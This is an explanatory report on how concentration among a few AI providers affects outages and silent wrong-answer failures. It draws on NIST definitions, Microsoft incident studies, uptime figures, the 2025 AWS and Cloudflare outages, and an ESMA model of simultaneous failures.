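# Availability failures and integrity failures when few providers supply AI

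## Provider concentration and the two kinds of failure

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence send each request over the internet to a model that another company trained and operates. A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, earn most of the revenue. Provider concentration is the degree to which a few companies supply the models, serving systems or computing capacity that most AI deployments rely on. A deployment is one product, agent or business process that runs on a provider's model. Concentration matters for reliability because one supplier's fault can affect many deployments at once. In an availability failure, the service returns nothing, returns errors or is too slow to use. In an integrity failure, the service answers but does not behave as it should, because of error, bias, a faulty change or an attack.

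Suppose a thousand retailers each run a customer-service agent on the same model, and each agent decides 20 refund requests an hour. If the provider goes down for two hours, 40 requests pile up at each firm, or 40,000 in all. Every firm notices the outage within minutes, and the agents work through the queue when service returns. Some customers leave annoyed, but hardly any lose a refund.

Now suppose the provider instead updates the model, and the new version misapplies a common clause in return policies, so the agents wrongly refuse one request in twenty. Nobody notices for two weeks. In those 336 hours, each agent decides 6,720 requests and gets 336 of them wrong. Across the thousand firms, that makes 336,000 wrong decisions, more than eight times as many requests as the outage delayed, even though the service is up the whole time. Each firm sees only 24 wrong refusals a day among 480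 decisions, and customers dispute correct refusals too.

The numbers are made up, but the setting is realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites invented refund policies in 2022 as an early AI incident. Customer support is also a growing use of AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that support teams accounted for 13.3% of classified AI spending in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June, among the American businesses whose spending the finance company Ramp tracks.

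### Two terms from computer security

Security engineers traditionally try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The leading definition of *availability* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". This definition also applies to AI services. A refund agent that cannot reach its model has lost availability in the same sense as a bank whose database is down.

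The definition of integrity has to be stretched further. NIST's *integrity* entry usually defines the term as protection against the improper modification or destruction of information, and many of the variants specify that the alteration is unauthorised. A file has integrity if it is still the file that someone stored. Read literally, this definition would not count the refund fault as an integrity failure, even though the decisions were wrong. The provider was entitled to change its model, the new version reached the servers intact, and nobody tampered with an answer on its way to a customer.

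NIST's definition of *system integrity* comes closer. It concerns a system that "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner", so it tests behaviour rather than data, although it too requires freedom from unauthorised manipulation. Satellite navigation is probably the best precedent for the retailers' case, in which the decisions were incorrect and no warning came. For positioning and timing services, NIST lists a sense of integrity that measures how far users can trust the correctness of the information they receive, and that includes the system's ability to warn them promptly when they should not use it.

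NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning already separates an "availability breakdown" from an "integrity violation", in which an attacker forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives". The taxonomy covers deliberate attacks and leaves out flaws such as ordinary inaccuracy. In the wider sense, an integrity failure does not require an attacker. It occurs whenever the service answers but behaves wrongly, whether the cause is a bias left over from training, a careless update or a successful attack.

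Integrity in the wider sense is harder to check. A checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) will reveal a change to a single character in a stored file, but there is no equivalent test for correct behaviour. Someone has to judge what the right refund decision was, and the provider, the retailer, the customer and a court may not agree.

### Measuring availability

Engineers calculate availability from two averages, the time a service runs between failures and the time a repair takes:

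availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A service that runs for 198 hours on average and then needs two hours of repair is available 99% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so at 99% availability the service is down for 87.6 hours a year, or more than three and a half days. At 99.9%, it is down for 8.76 hours.

Availability can also be calculated from rates. Let λ be the incident rate, the probability per hour that a working service fails, and μ the repair rate, the probability per hour that a failed one recovers. The average time to failure is then 1/λ, the average time to repair is 1/μ, and availability is μ/(λ + μ). A provider at 99% can therefore reach 99.9% either by failing a tenth as often or by repairing ten times as fast. The retailers would notice the difference, because the first option leaves four or five two-hour outages a year and the second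 leaves about 44 twelve-minute outages.

Integrity has no standard counterpart to this formula. A retailer could estimate the share of decisions that were right, but only by checking a sample against an agreed standard. The time before repair starts also differs. In an outage, somebody starts work on the fault almost at once. With the refund fault, restoring the old model might take an hour, but nearly all of the two weeks passed before anyone knew about the fault.

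In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) classify faults in gateways, the software that routes a firm's requests among several model providers, and treat detection as the more important axis. "Loud" failures trigger ordinary monitoring through error codes, timeouts or crashes. "Silent" failures return the wrong content with the web's standard code for success. In one silent failure, which they found by stress-testing a gateway, two processes serving the same conversation overwrote each other's record of it, so the model answered from a history that was missing earlier turns. Response times, error rates and server health all looked normal. The fault was discovered only because a separate test of the model's consistency over long conversations showed unexplained drops.

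Their catalogue has five entries, three loud and two silent, which is too few to estimate how common either kind is. Their view that silent failures are the most severe rests mainly on the argument that engineers fix the failures monitoring catches and the others persist. That seems right for the refund case, though a loud failure in a hospital could do more harm than a silent one in a shoe shop.

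### The layers of supply

The thousand retailers share a model, but they may share other things as well. It helps to separate four layers:

- **Model:** the trained weights, meaning the numbers that fix how the model responds, in a particular version.
- **Serving system:** the software that receives requests, queues them, applies usage limits, runs the model and returns the answer.
- **Cloud:** the company that rents out the machines, along with networking, storage and login services.
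- **Data centre:** the building, with its chips, power and cooling.

Faults in the data centre and the cloud mostly stop the service. A fault in the weights leaves the service running but changes the answers, which could alter the terms on which an agent grants refunds. A fault in the serving system can stop the service or change the answers, as the vanished conversation turns show.

The layers also have different owners, which makes it hard to tell who depends on whom. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that cloud partners own nearly all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to these developers' models through their own interfaces. Such sales brought in perhaps 20 to 25% of the revenue from answering requests to Anthropic's models in 2025.

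Two retailers might run the same Anthropic model, one through Anthropic and one through Amazon. A crash in Anthropic's own serving system could leave the Amazon customer unaffected, but a faulty model version would affect both retailers once both services offered it. Retailers that chose rival models may still depend on the same company's machines, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rented capacity from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, in 2026.

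### How concentrated the supply is

The usual summary measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is a little over three for an index of 0.30. If the shares count deployments, the index is also the probability that two deployments picked at random depend on the same supplier, which makes it useful for studying shared failure.

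Estimates of the model market vary depending on who produces them. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), from a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts Anthropic well ahead in what enterprises spend on calling models from their software. According to The Decoder, a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56% of model spending, and the executives expected it to keep most of that share in 2026. For the cloud layer, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives figures from Synergy Research Group that cover all cloud infrastructure, including non-AI uses.

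| Market | Source | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise model spending, 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 0.28 |
| Enterprise model spending, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 0.41 |
| Large firms' model spending, 2026 (expected) | The Decoder | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 0.35 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 0.14 |

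The index column is calculated from the shares that each source lists; suppliers too small to be listed would add about 0.01 at most. The two investors disagree about who leads, and each puts its own company first, but both sets of figures show a model market about as concentrated as one with two or three equal suppliers. The cloud market looks more like one with seven equal suppliers.

Spending is an imperfect guide to how many deployments would fail together. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so spending shares mostly reflect the choices of a few very heavy users. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models, which firms can download and run themselves, at 4% of spending but 19% of usage. A more relevant figure is Trout and colleagues' estimate that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

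In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI from any provider. So at least 28.6% paid both companies, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Paying both does not mean that a business's agents could switch from one to the other, since a retailer may well use one company's model to write code and the other's to decide refunds.

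Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter. These shares probably overstate the danger of many chips failing together, because a fire or power cut at one building leaves the owner's other sites running. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, however, so a flaw in those weights is present wherever the model runs.

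### Borderline cases

Some failures do not fit neatly into either the availability or the integrity category. The most workable rule is to classify them by what the deployment receives, regardless of the cause.

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer may send in a given period, and any request over the cap returns an error. The service is then unavailable to that customer, even if the provider's other customers notice nothing. Rate limits can also prolong a brief fault. In a test by Pandey and Singh, a provider returned a momentary error, and 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval. They hit the rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

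Slow answers are an availability failure once they come too late to use. One definition that NIST lists requires service "within an acceptable period of time", and what is acceptable depends on the deployment. A forty-second delay ruins a live chat but makes no difference to a batch of refunds that an agent processes overnight.

A wrongful refusal is an integrity failure, because a model that declines to handle a legitimate refund request has responded with the wrong answer. Refusing a fraudulent request is not a failure. A model that suddenly refuses everything is harder to classify. Customers would experience it as an outage and notice it about as quickly, but a monitor that checks only for error codes would show a healthy service.

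A shortage of capacity may lead a provider to reduce quality silently, which is an integrity failure. A provider with too few chips to meet demand can turn requests away, an availability failure that everyone sees, or it can keep answering with a smaller model or a compressed version of the same one, which few users will notice. It is unclear how often providers do this. Pandey and Singh include such unannounced switches in their scheme, but they found no case documented well enough to enter in their catalogue.

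Withdrawing a model can cause either an availability failure or an integrity failure. If the provider retires a version and requests to it return errors, the deployment has an availability failure that the retailer can end only by moving to another model. If the provider redirects those requests to a successor, the agent keeps working, and any new mistakes in its refund decisions are an integrity failure.

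### Whether the two risks move together

Concentration could plausibly reduce each customer's expected downtime while increasing the risk that many customers go down at once. Suppose the thousand retailers start out spread over ten small providers, each with 99% availability, and all move to one large provider that can afford better engineering and reaches 99.9%. Each retailer's expected downtime falls from 87.6 hours a year to 8.76, but all thousand now go down at the same time.

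The move's effect on refund errors is much less clear. The large provider may test its updates more carefully, but any mistake it misses reaches every retailer, and faster repairs do little to shorten the two weeks when nobody is checking. Staying with ten providers might not have helped much either, if ten models trained on similar text would all have misapplied the clause. The question is whether concentration moves availability risk and integrity risk in the same direction, both for a single retailer and for all thousand together.

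## How AI services go down and whether large providers go down less

In the example, the thousand retailers gained from moving to one large provider because it had 99.9% availability and the small ones had 99%. Whether real AI providers differ in that way depends on what usually breaks and whether size helps a provider prevent or repair it.

### Where a request can fail

A refund agent sends each request to an application programming interface (API), the address at which a provider accepts requests from other companies' software. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe how Microsoft's system for serving models then handles the request. An API gateway receives it first. A load balancer groups it with others and picks machines that have room, using regular test requests (health probes) to find out which machines are working. An inference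 engine, the software that loads the weights and runs the model, then produces the answer on clusters of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A separate control plane distributes settings to all these parts.

A fault in routing or login blocks requests that the rest of the system could have answered. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a routing rule that sent much of the company's chat traffic to the wrong internal service on 24 June 2025. Most requests to that part of the API failed for 13 minutes, until engineers removed the rule. Logins can fail separately. According to Anthropic's incident log (2026), users of its chat website and coding tool had trouble logging in for at least an hour on 13 November 2026.

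Load balancers can send requests to a machine that cannot answer them. Ranganathan and colleagues think this happened often at Microsoft, because 74% of the severe incidents they studied produced the web's generic server error.

Inference engines fail mostly because they run out of time or memory. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the engine keeps intermediate results for every open request in the accelerators' memory. When a burst of long requests fills that memory, new requests queue, and some wait until the connection times out. In one case at Microsoft, the front end timed out on long requests, so customers got errors even though the engine went on to finish the work. Engineers dealt with this partly by sending answers piece by piece, which keeps the connection open. For one affected customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February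 2025 to 0.47% in March.

Large models run across several accelerators, so one failed machine or broken link can stop the others that share the work. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* that faulty chips can instead keep processing requests and return gibberish, so an integrity failure can start in the hardware as well as in the weights.

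### Microsoft's incident records

Ranganathan and colleagues reviewed all 156 incidents on this system between April and June 2025 that Microsoft rated 2 or 2.5 for severity. The scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. Five engineers used the incident database, post-mortems and system logs to assign each incident to one of four causes. When the team labelled 31 of the incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched.

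| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates, bad machines, broken links |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers, invalid outputs |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faults during rollouts, poor alerts |

Timeouts and exhausted resources make up about 69% of the engine failures, or roughly 40% of all incidents. The causes overlap more than the table shows, because an incident with several causes was counted only under the one listed first in its summary.

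Automatic alerts came before any customer report in 115 of the severe incidents (74%), but not in the other 41. A retailer whose agent stops working will notice quickly, but it may have to tell the provider.

About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, an address that serves a particular model. This is good evidence that a large provider can contain its faults, but one endpoint may serve a great many customers. The sample also has no incidents from the two most critical grades, 0 and 1, where failures across many endpoints would be most likely.

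Recovery was slow. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up on the same incidents by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, reports a median of six to eight hours from onset to mitigation, depending on the month. In May, the slowest 25% of incidents took 49 hours or more. Nearly half of the incidents needed no technical action, but someone still had to confirm that. Another 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings.

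The earlier study by Chen and colleagues covers Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitoring systems, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average. Immaturity may partly explain the difference, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

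Both studies are mainly about availability failures. Among the severe incidents Chen and colleagues analysed in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or malfunctioning content filters. In the 2025 sample, misconfiguration led to invalid output in about five of 156 incidents. Wrong answers may be rare at Microsoft, or they may seldom be recorded as incidents.

### What the providers' status pages add

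Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI posted publicly up to August 2024. On average, OpenAI's API had an incident every 5.64 days and took 2.56 hours to resolve it, while Anthropic's had one every 5.22 days and took 2.81 hours.

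These averages allow a rough check on the headline availability figures. Chu and colleagues measure the interval from the start of one incident to the start of the next, so OpenAI's API spent about 2.56 ÷ (5.64 × 24), or 1.9%, of the time in some kind of incident. That would put availability at 98.1%, whereas their published figure is 99.82%.

Much of the gap comes from incidents that never caused an outage. The rest comes from a discount that OpenAI applies to partial outages, which Chu and colleagues adopt for every provider:

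availability = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes

Without the discount, the availability of OpenAI's API is about 99.58%, which means more than twice as much downtime. The discount makes sense for a provider that wants to average over its customers, but it misleads an affected retailer, whose refund agent may be completely down.

Incidents clustered between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they were more frequent on weekdays. Outages therefore probably interrupt more work than they would if they were spread evenly over time.

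The two larger providers differed in how well they contained faults. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, whereas 58% of OpenAI's affected only one of its four. Size alone evidently does not determine how many of a provider's services a fault affects.

### The case for scale

One argument that large providers should be more reliable is that they need proportionally fewer spare machines. Suppose each machine works 99% of the time and machines fail independently. A retailer that runs its own model on one machine gets 99% availability. Adding a second machine raises this to 99.99%, because both are down only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, but doubles the hardware bill. A provider that needs 100 machines can keep at least that many running more than 99.99% of the time by adding seven spares, which raises its hardware bill by 7%.

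Regions, which are groups of data centres in one area, work in a similar way. A provider with two regions has to keep twice the capacity it needs so that it can survive losing one. With five regions, it has to keep only 25% extra, because the other four can share the lost region's work.

Large providers also spend less on staffing per customer. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs. That is a serious expense for one retailer, but a trivial one when a thousand retailers share it. A team that sees many failures can also write down what worked. Chen and colleagues find that engineers resolve incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide exists. A firm that has had only one such failure is unlikely to have written a guide.

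The last step is automatic rerouting. If health probes detect a bad endpoint, the load balancer can move its traffic elsewhere before many customers notice. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a case where moving traffic to another endpoint restored the success rate. But rerouting resolved only seven of their 156 incidents. That count probably understates its value, since a fault that rerouting fixes at once may never become a severe incident.

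AI may benefit less from all this than ordinary web services. Spare capacity helps only if it is free when something breaks, and accelerators are expensive enough that a provider facing heavy demand has reason to keep its spares in use. Ranganathan and colleagues report that spare accelerator capacity remained the limiting factor in recovering from faulty machines at Microsoft.

### How large systems spread a fault

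The arithmetic also depends on machines failing independently. A common cause is one fault that makes supposedly separate systems fail together. If a bad setting stops all 107 of the provider's machines for 0.1% of the year, availability cannot exceed 99.9%, however many spares the provider adds. Two outages in late 2025 show how this happens. Neither company involved mainly develops models, but AI services run on the same kinds of cloud and network systems.

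Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The outage began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. AWS had three independent updaters keeping the DNS record current, for resilience.

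One updater fell behind while applying an old plan for the DNS record. A second applied a much newer plan and then began deleting outdated ones. Before the second updater finished, the first overwrote the new plan with the old one. The first updater had checked that its plan was current, but that check was out of date by then. The second updater then deleted the old plan, which was now live, and left the DNS record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

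They restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but the trouble continued. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. It fell so far behind that its attempts expired before they could finish. Later, health checks failed on working machines whose network settings had not yet arrived, and automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service until engineers turned off the failover.

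Other regions provided some protection, since customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables there could still use them. But some customers of Redshift, an AWS data warehouse, could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the login process depended on Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate users, because it was designed to handle a subsystem that failed to respond and this one responded with invalid data.

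The second outage, on 18 November, involved Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that builds a file for the company's bot-detection model then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries. The model normally used about 60. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly.

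Machines with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed on the oversized file and returned errors. The problem was hard to diagnose because good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, so the team suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began, and all systems were working by 17:06. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, 2025).

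On the older version of the software, the same file caused no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. The file therefore caused an availability failure for some customers and an integrity failure for others.

These cases show that redundancy and fast distribution can spread a mistake, but two famous outages are not enough evidence that large companies go down more often than small ones. A customer who lost service for the whole AWS outage would still have had 99.83% availability that year if nothing else went wrong. A retailer running two machines of its own might do better or much worse.

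### Uptime in 2026

Providers publish uptime figures for their AI services, but the figures cover different periods. The Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls the Claude API's figure for the 90 days to late April substandard for enterprise software. Most of the other figures come from the status pages of Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026), with a later Anthropic figure from August. The last column converts each percentage into hours of downtime over 90 days.

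| Service | Period | Uptime | Hours down per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April | 99.05% | 20.5 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August | 99.46% | 11.7 |
| Claude chat website | 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% | 13.8 |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 |

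On these figures, Anthropic, one of the two largest suppliers, did better than the 99% availability assumed for small providers in the retailers' example but fell well short of the 99.9% assumed for the large one. OpenAI did far better, but its figure is an average over all customer tiers, models and types of error, and OpenAI warns that individual customers' availability may differ. An outage of one model can barely change such an average.

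Incident totals suggest a much smaller difference between OpenAI and Anthropic than the uptime figures imply. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), from a company that monitors status pages, adds up 44.8 hours of incidents at OpenAI that month and 88.8 hours at Anthropic, so OpenAI reported about half as much incident time. OpenAI's uptime window also closed before some later disruptions. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days in July, and Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September.

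User complaints provide an independent check on the providers' status pages. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives figures from Ookla, an internet-measurement company, on days when a service received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Together, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had two. The median covers the whole period, so a service that gained users quickly would have crossed the threshold more easily towards the end. Still, both the complaints and the status pages indicate that Claude had a worse start to 2026 than ChatGPT.

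Anthropic's history doesn't fit well with the argument that larger providers go down less. Chu and colleagues report that its API was available 99.92% of the time between July 2023 and August 2024, when the company was much smaller. If the later status pages count outages in a similar way, the share of time it was down had grown more than sixfold by 2026. The cause may be growth rather than size. Chu and colleagues suggest that new products and a surge in demand explain a decline in Anthropic's availability after April 2024. A large provider with steadier demand might show the benefits of scale more clearly.

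### Comparing large providers with small ones

The closest thing to a size comparison in Chu and colleagues' data is between Character.AI, the smaller provider, and ChatGPT and Claude. Character.AI averaged 99.59% availability, slightly below ChatGPT's 99.66% and Claude's 99.84%. It had incidents less often than either but took longer to resolve them, which fits the idea that larger companies are better staffed for repairs. But this is one company with a different product, and the differences are small.

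Incident counts are even less helpful. In IsDown's table for January 2026, Google Gemini, DeepSeek, xAI and several smaller providers have no incidents, yet Gemini had seven of Ookla's heavy complaint days that quarter. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) for February warns that a provider with more incidents may simply be more open about them. The same problem affects APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report Q3 2026* (2026), which ranks Anthropic third among 71 software services for major incidents, with 32. The shipping-software company Shippo and the cloud provider OVHcloud tie for first with 43 each.

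Firms that run models on their own machines are missing from all these records. They rarely publish outages because they have no outside customers to notify and little to gain from publicizing them. Large providers face more pressure to disclose. AWS, for example, commits to publishing a summary after any failure with broad and significant customer impact. If a thousand retailers each hosted a model and lost 20 hours a quarter, none of those outages might appear in the public record, even though a provider that lost 10 hours would make the news.

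This bias makes large providers look less reliable than self-hosters, but discounting partial outages and averaging over many models make them look more reliable than their customers find them. It is hard to say which effect is bigger. The scale advantage is plausible for AI and supported by the arithmetic of spare machines and shared staff, but it remains unproven. A fair test would send the same requests every minute to large providers, small providers and self-hosted systems running comparable models, and count errors and late answers the same way for each.

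## When many customers lose service at the same time

Even if large providers were down as much as small ones, concentration would cause more customers to lose service at the same time. If a thousand retailers each ran their own model, their outages would happen independently. If they were split evenly among four providers instead, an outage at one provider would cut off 250 of them at once.

Economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a financial regulator, have modelled this effect for firms that move their computing to the cloud. Their model is not about AI, but it too has many firms depending on a few suppliers.

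### The ESMA model

Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021), in *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, consider 20 clearing members, the banks and brokers that settle trades through a clearing house. Each member either runs its critical systems itself or rents them from one of a few equally large cloud providers. When a provider has an outage, so do all its clients.

The model treats each system as a two-state Markov chain. In any given hour the system is up or down, and its chance of changing depends only on its present state, not on how long it has been there. With λ as the incident rate and μ as the repair rate, the share of time the system is down is

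τ = λ ÷ (λ + μ)

Asensio and colleagues had no outage data for clearing members, so they used reports from ten clearing houses. For the cloud, they used outages that Google Cloud reported between 2016 and 2020. The first two rows of the table give their estimates, and the other rows follow from those.

| | Members' own systems | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate per hour | 0.18% | 0.056% |
| Repair rate per hour | 78% | 24% |
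| Average downtime | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Outages a year | about 16 | about 5 |
| Average length of an outage | 1.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Hours down a year | 20 | 20 |

The cloud fails less than a third as often but takes more than three times as long to recover. Asensio and colleagues assume that the cloud reduces average downtime, but under their published rates average downtime is equal. Any difference in joint failures must therefore come from timing.

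They define a systemic event as at least three members being down at once, because a clearing house could not exchange collateral with several of its counterparties. If members run their own systems and fail independently, the chance that three particular members are all down in a given hour is 0.0023³, or about 1 in 82 million. There are 1,140 ways to pick three members out of 20, so three or more are down together about 0.00135% of the time, or seven minutes a year.

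In the cloud, four providers serve five members each, so any outage cuts off at least five of them. At least one provider is down 0.93% of the time, or 81 hours a year. Joint failures are therefore about 690 times as common, although each member still loses the same 20 hours a year.

Asensio and colleagues report that cloud outsourcing raises the risk of the same three members being down together for at least two hours by a factor of about a thousand. Based on their published rates, the factor should be nearly 50,000. Only 22% of members' own outages last into a second hour, so three simultaneous ones all do so about 1% of the time, compared with 76% of cloud outages. A factor of a thousand is much closer to the one-hour result.

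The article is also inconsistent about its set-up. The parameter table lists five providers and a threshold of four members, while the text uses four providers and a threshold of three. The text's numbers are probably the intended ones, because a later calculation about backups works only with them. The table's numbers would raise the one-hour ratio to about 88,000. Asensio and colleagues warn against treating their results as accurate point estimates, and these discrepancies are a good reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, although its direction is much more certain.

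A 2022 ESMA working paper found, from a small sample, that cloud outages are rarer but longer, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Mitigating the risks of outsourcing IT infrastructure to cloud service providers* (2022).

The same reasoning extends to providers of unequal size. If every provider is down for a share τ of the time, and they fail independently, then

variance of the share of customers who are down = τ × (1 − τ) × Herfindahl-Hirschman index

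The average share of customers who are down is τ however concentrated the market is. Concentration affects only how far the share swings around that average, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of those swings. If τ is 0.23%, a thousand equal self-hosters have a concentration index of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures imply an index of 0.41 for enterprise model spending, which raises the standard deviation to 3.1 points. At that level, nobody is down in most hours, which is slightly better than under self-hosting, but a few hours are far worse.

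### Fewer outages or faster repairs

Some businesses can tolerate short outages and suffer only from long ones. Clearing, for example, settles on the next day, so Asensio and colleagues also consider systemic events lasting at least eight hours, about the length of a trading day.

A cloud outage reaches eight hours if it goes unrepaired through seven hourly chances, which has a probability of 0.76⁷, or about 15%. The four providers have about 20 outages a year between them, so almost three a year last that long. Halving the incident rate would halve that number. Doubling the hourly chance of repair to 48% would reduce it much more, because the higher chance applies in each of the seven hours. Only 0.52⁷, or about 1%, of outages would then reach eight hours, which is about one every five years.

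Cloud providers would have to be perfect to match the members' own systems on this measure. Only about one in 40,000 of the members' own outages would last eight hours, so three such outages at once would essentially never happen. Asensio and colleagues therefore also try an easier target, in which members repair their own systems only as fast as the cloud does. Doubling the cloud's repair rate is enough to meet this target, but halving its incident rate is not.

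All this assumes that a failed system has the same chance of recovery every hour. Asensio and colleagues could not test that assumption, because clearing houses report only their total downtime per quarter. The Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied suggest that it does not hold for AI services. If the chance of repair had been constant, the median repair time implies that only about 1% of incidents would have lasted at least 49 hours, but in May 2025 a quarter did.

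Some faults are evidently much harder to repair than others, so an outage that has lasted a day is likely to last a good while longer. A provider that wants to prevent long outages may gain little from speeding up typical repairs. It would have to find out what the hardest faults to repair have in common.

The best provider for the thousand retailers depends on what their customers will tolerate. If a refund can wait until the evening, the retailers should prefer a provider that fails often but recovers in minutes. If each interruption loses a live conversation, they should prefer one that rarely fails.

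### What a backup achieves in the model

Asensio and colleagues then give each member a backup at a second provider and assume that it can switch instantly, so a member loses service only if both its providers fail. Each provider's five clients spread their backups evenly over the other three providers. When two providers fail together, about a third of each one's clients lose service, or 3.3 members in total on average, just over the threshold of three.

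With backups, one provider's failure therefore no longer causes a systemic event. Two or more of the four providers are down together for only about 17 minutes a year, compared with 81 hours in the cloud without backups and seven minutes when members run their own systems. Asensio and colleagues also conclude that backups reduce the risk to about the level without the cloud. For two-hour events, however, by their published rates, backups cut the risk by a factor of several hundred but leave it about 130 times as high as without the cloud.

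Few firms may choose to pay for a backup. It prevents most of its owner's 20 hours of downtime a year, but part of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market, who no longer have to deal with several failed counterparties at once. Asensio and colleagues find that a firm may be better off moving to the cloud without a backup even when the whole system would gain if every firm had one. Technology's Legal Edge notes that ESMA's working paper says firms currently outsource without backups.

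The calculation also depends on the providers failing independently. If they do, a customer with two providers, each down 0.23% of the time, loses both for about three minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that also affect the other, the customer loses both for about two hours a year, which is still a tenth of the downtime with one provider.

Google's availability targets give some indication of how independently its groups of machines fail. Asensio and colleagues cite a target of 99.9% for each zone, a group of machines that Google keeps largely separate from others nearby, and 99.99% for a region containing several zones. If two zones failed independently, both would be down at once only 0.0001% of the time. The region's target allows 0.01%, a hundred times as much. Google may simply be cautious about what it promises, but the gap is large enough to allow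 for many failures that affect several zones at once.

People in the industry told ESMA that cloud providers have different security strategies, which should make it harder for one attack to hit several of them. Distance between providers offers similar protection against natural disasters. Neither protects two providers from a failure at a supplier they share.

### Testing the independence of the firms

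The members' own systems may not be independent either. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming they are makes operating without the cloud look safer than it is. Even a small amount of shared failure would greatly increase the estimate of seven minutes a year, because that estimate is based on three unrelated faults coinciding.

In the next table, each member is still down for 20 hours a year, but part of that downtime comes from events that bring down all 20 members at once. The last column compares the cloud's 81 hours of joint failure with the result.

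| Share of members' downtime from common events | Three or more members down together | Cloud risk relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 minutes a year | 690 times |
| 1% | 19 minutes a year | 260 times |
| 10% | 2.1 hours a year | 39 times |
| 100% | 20 hours a year | 4 times |

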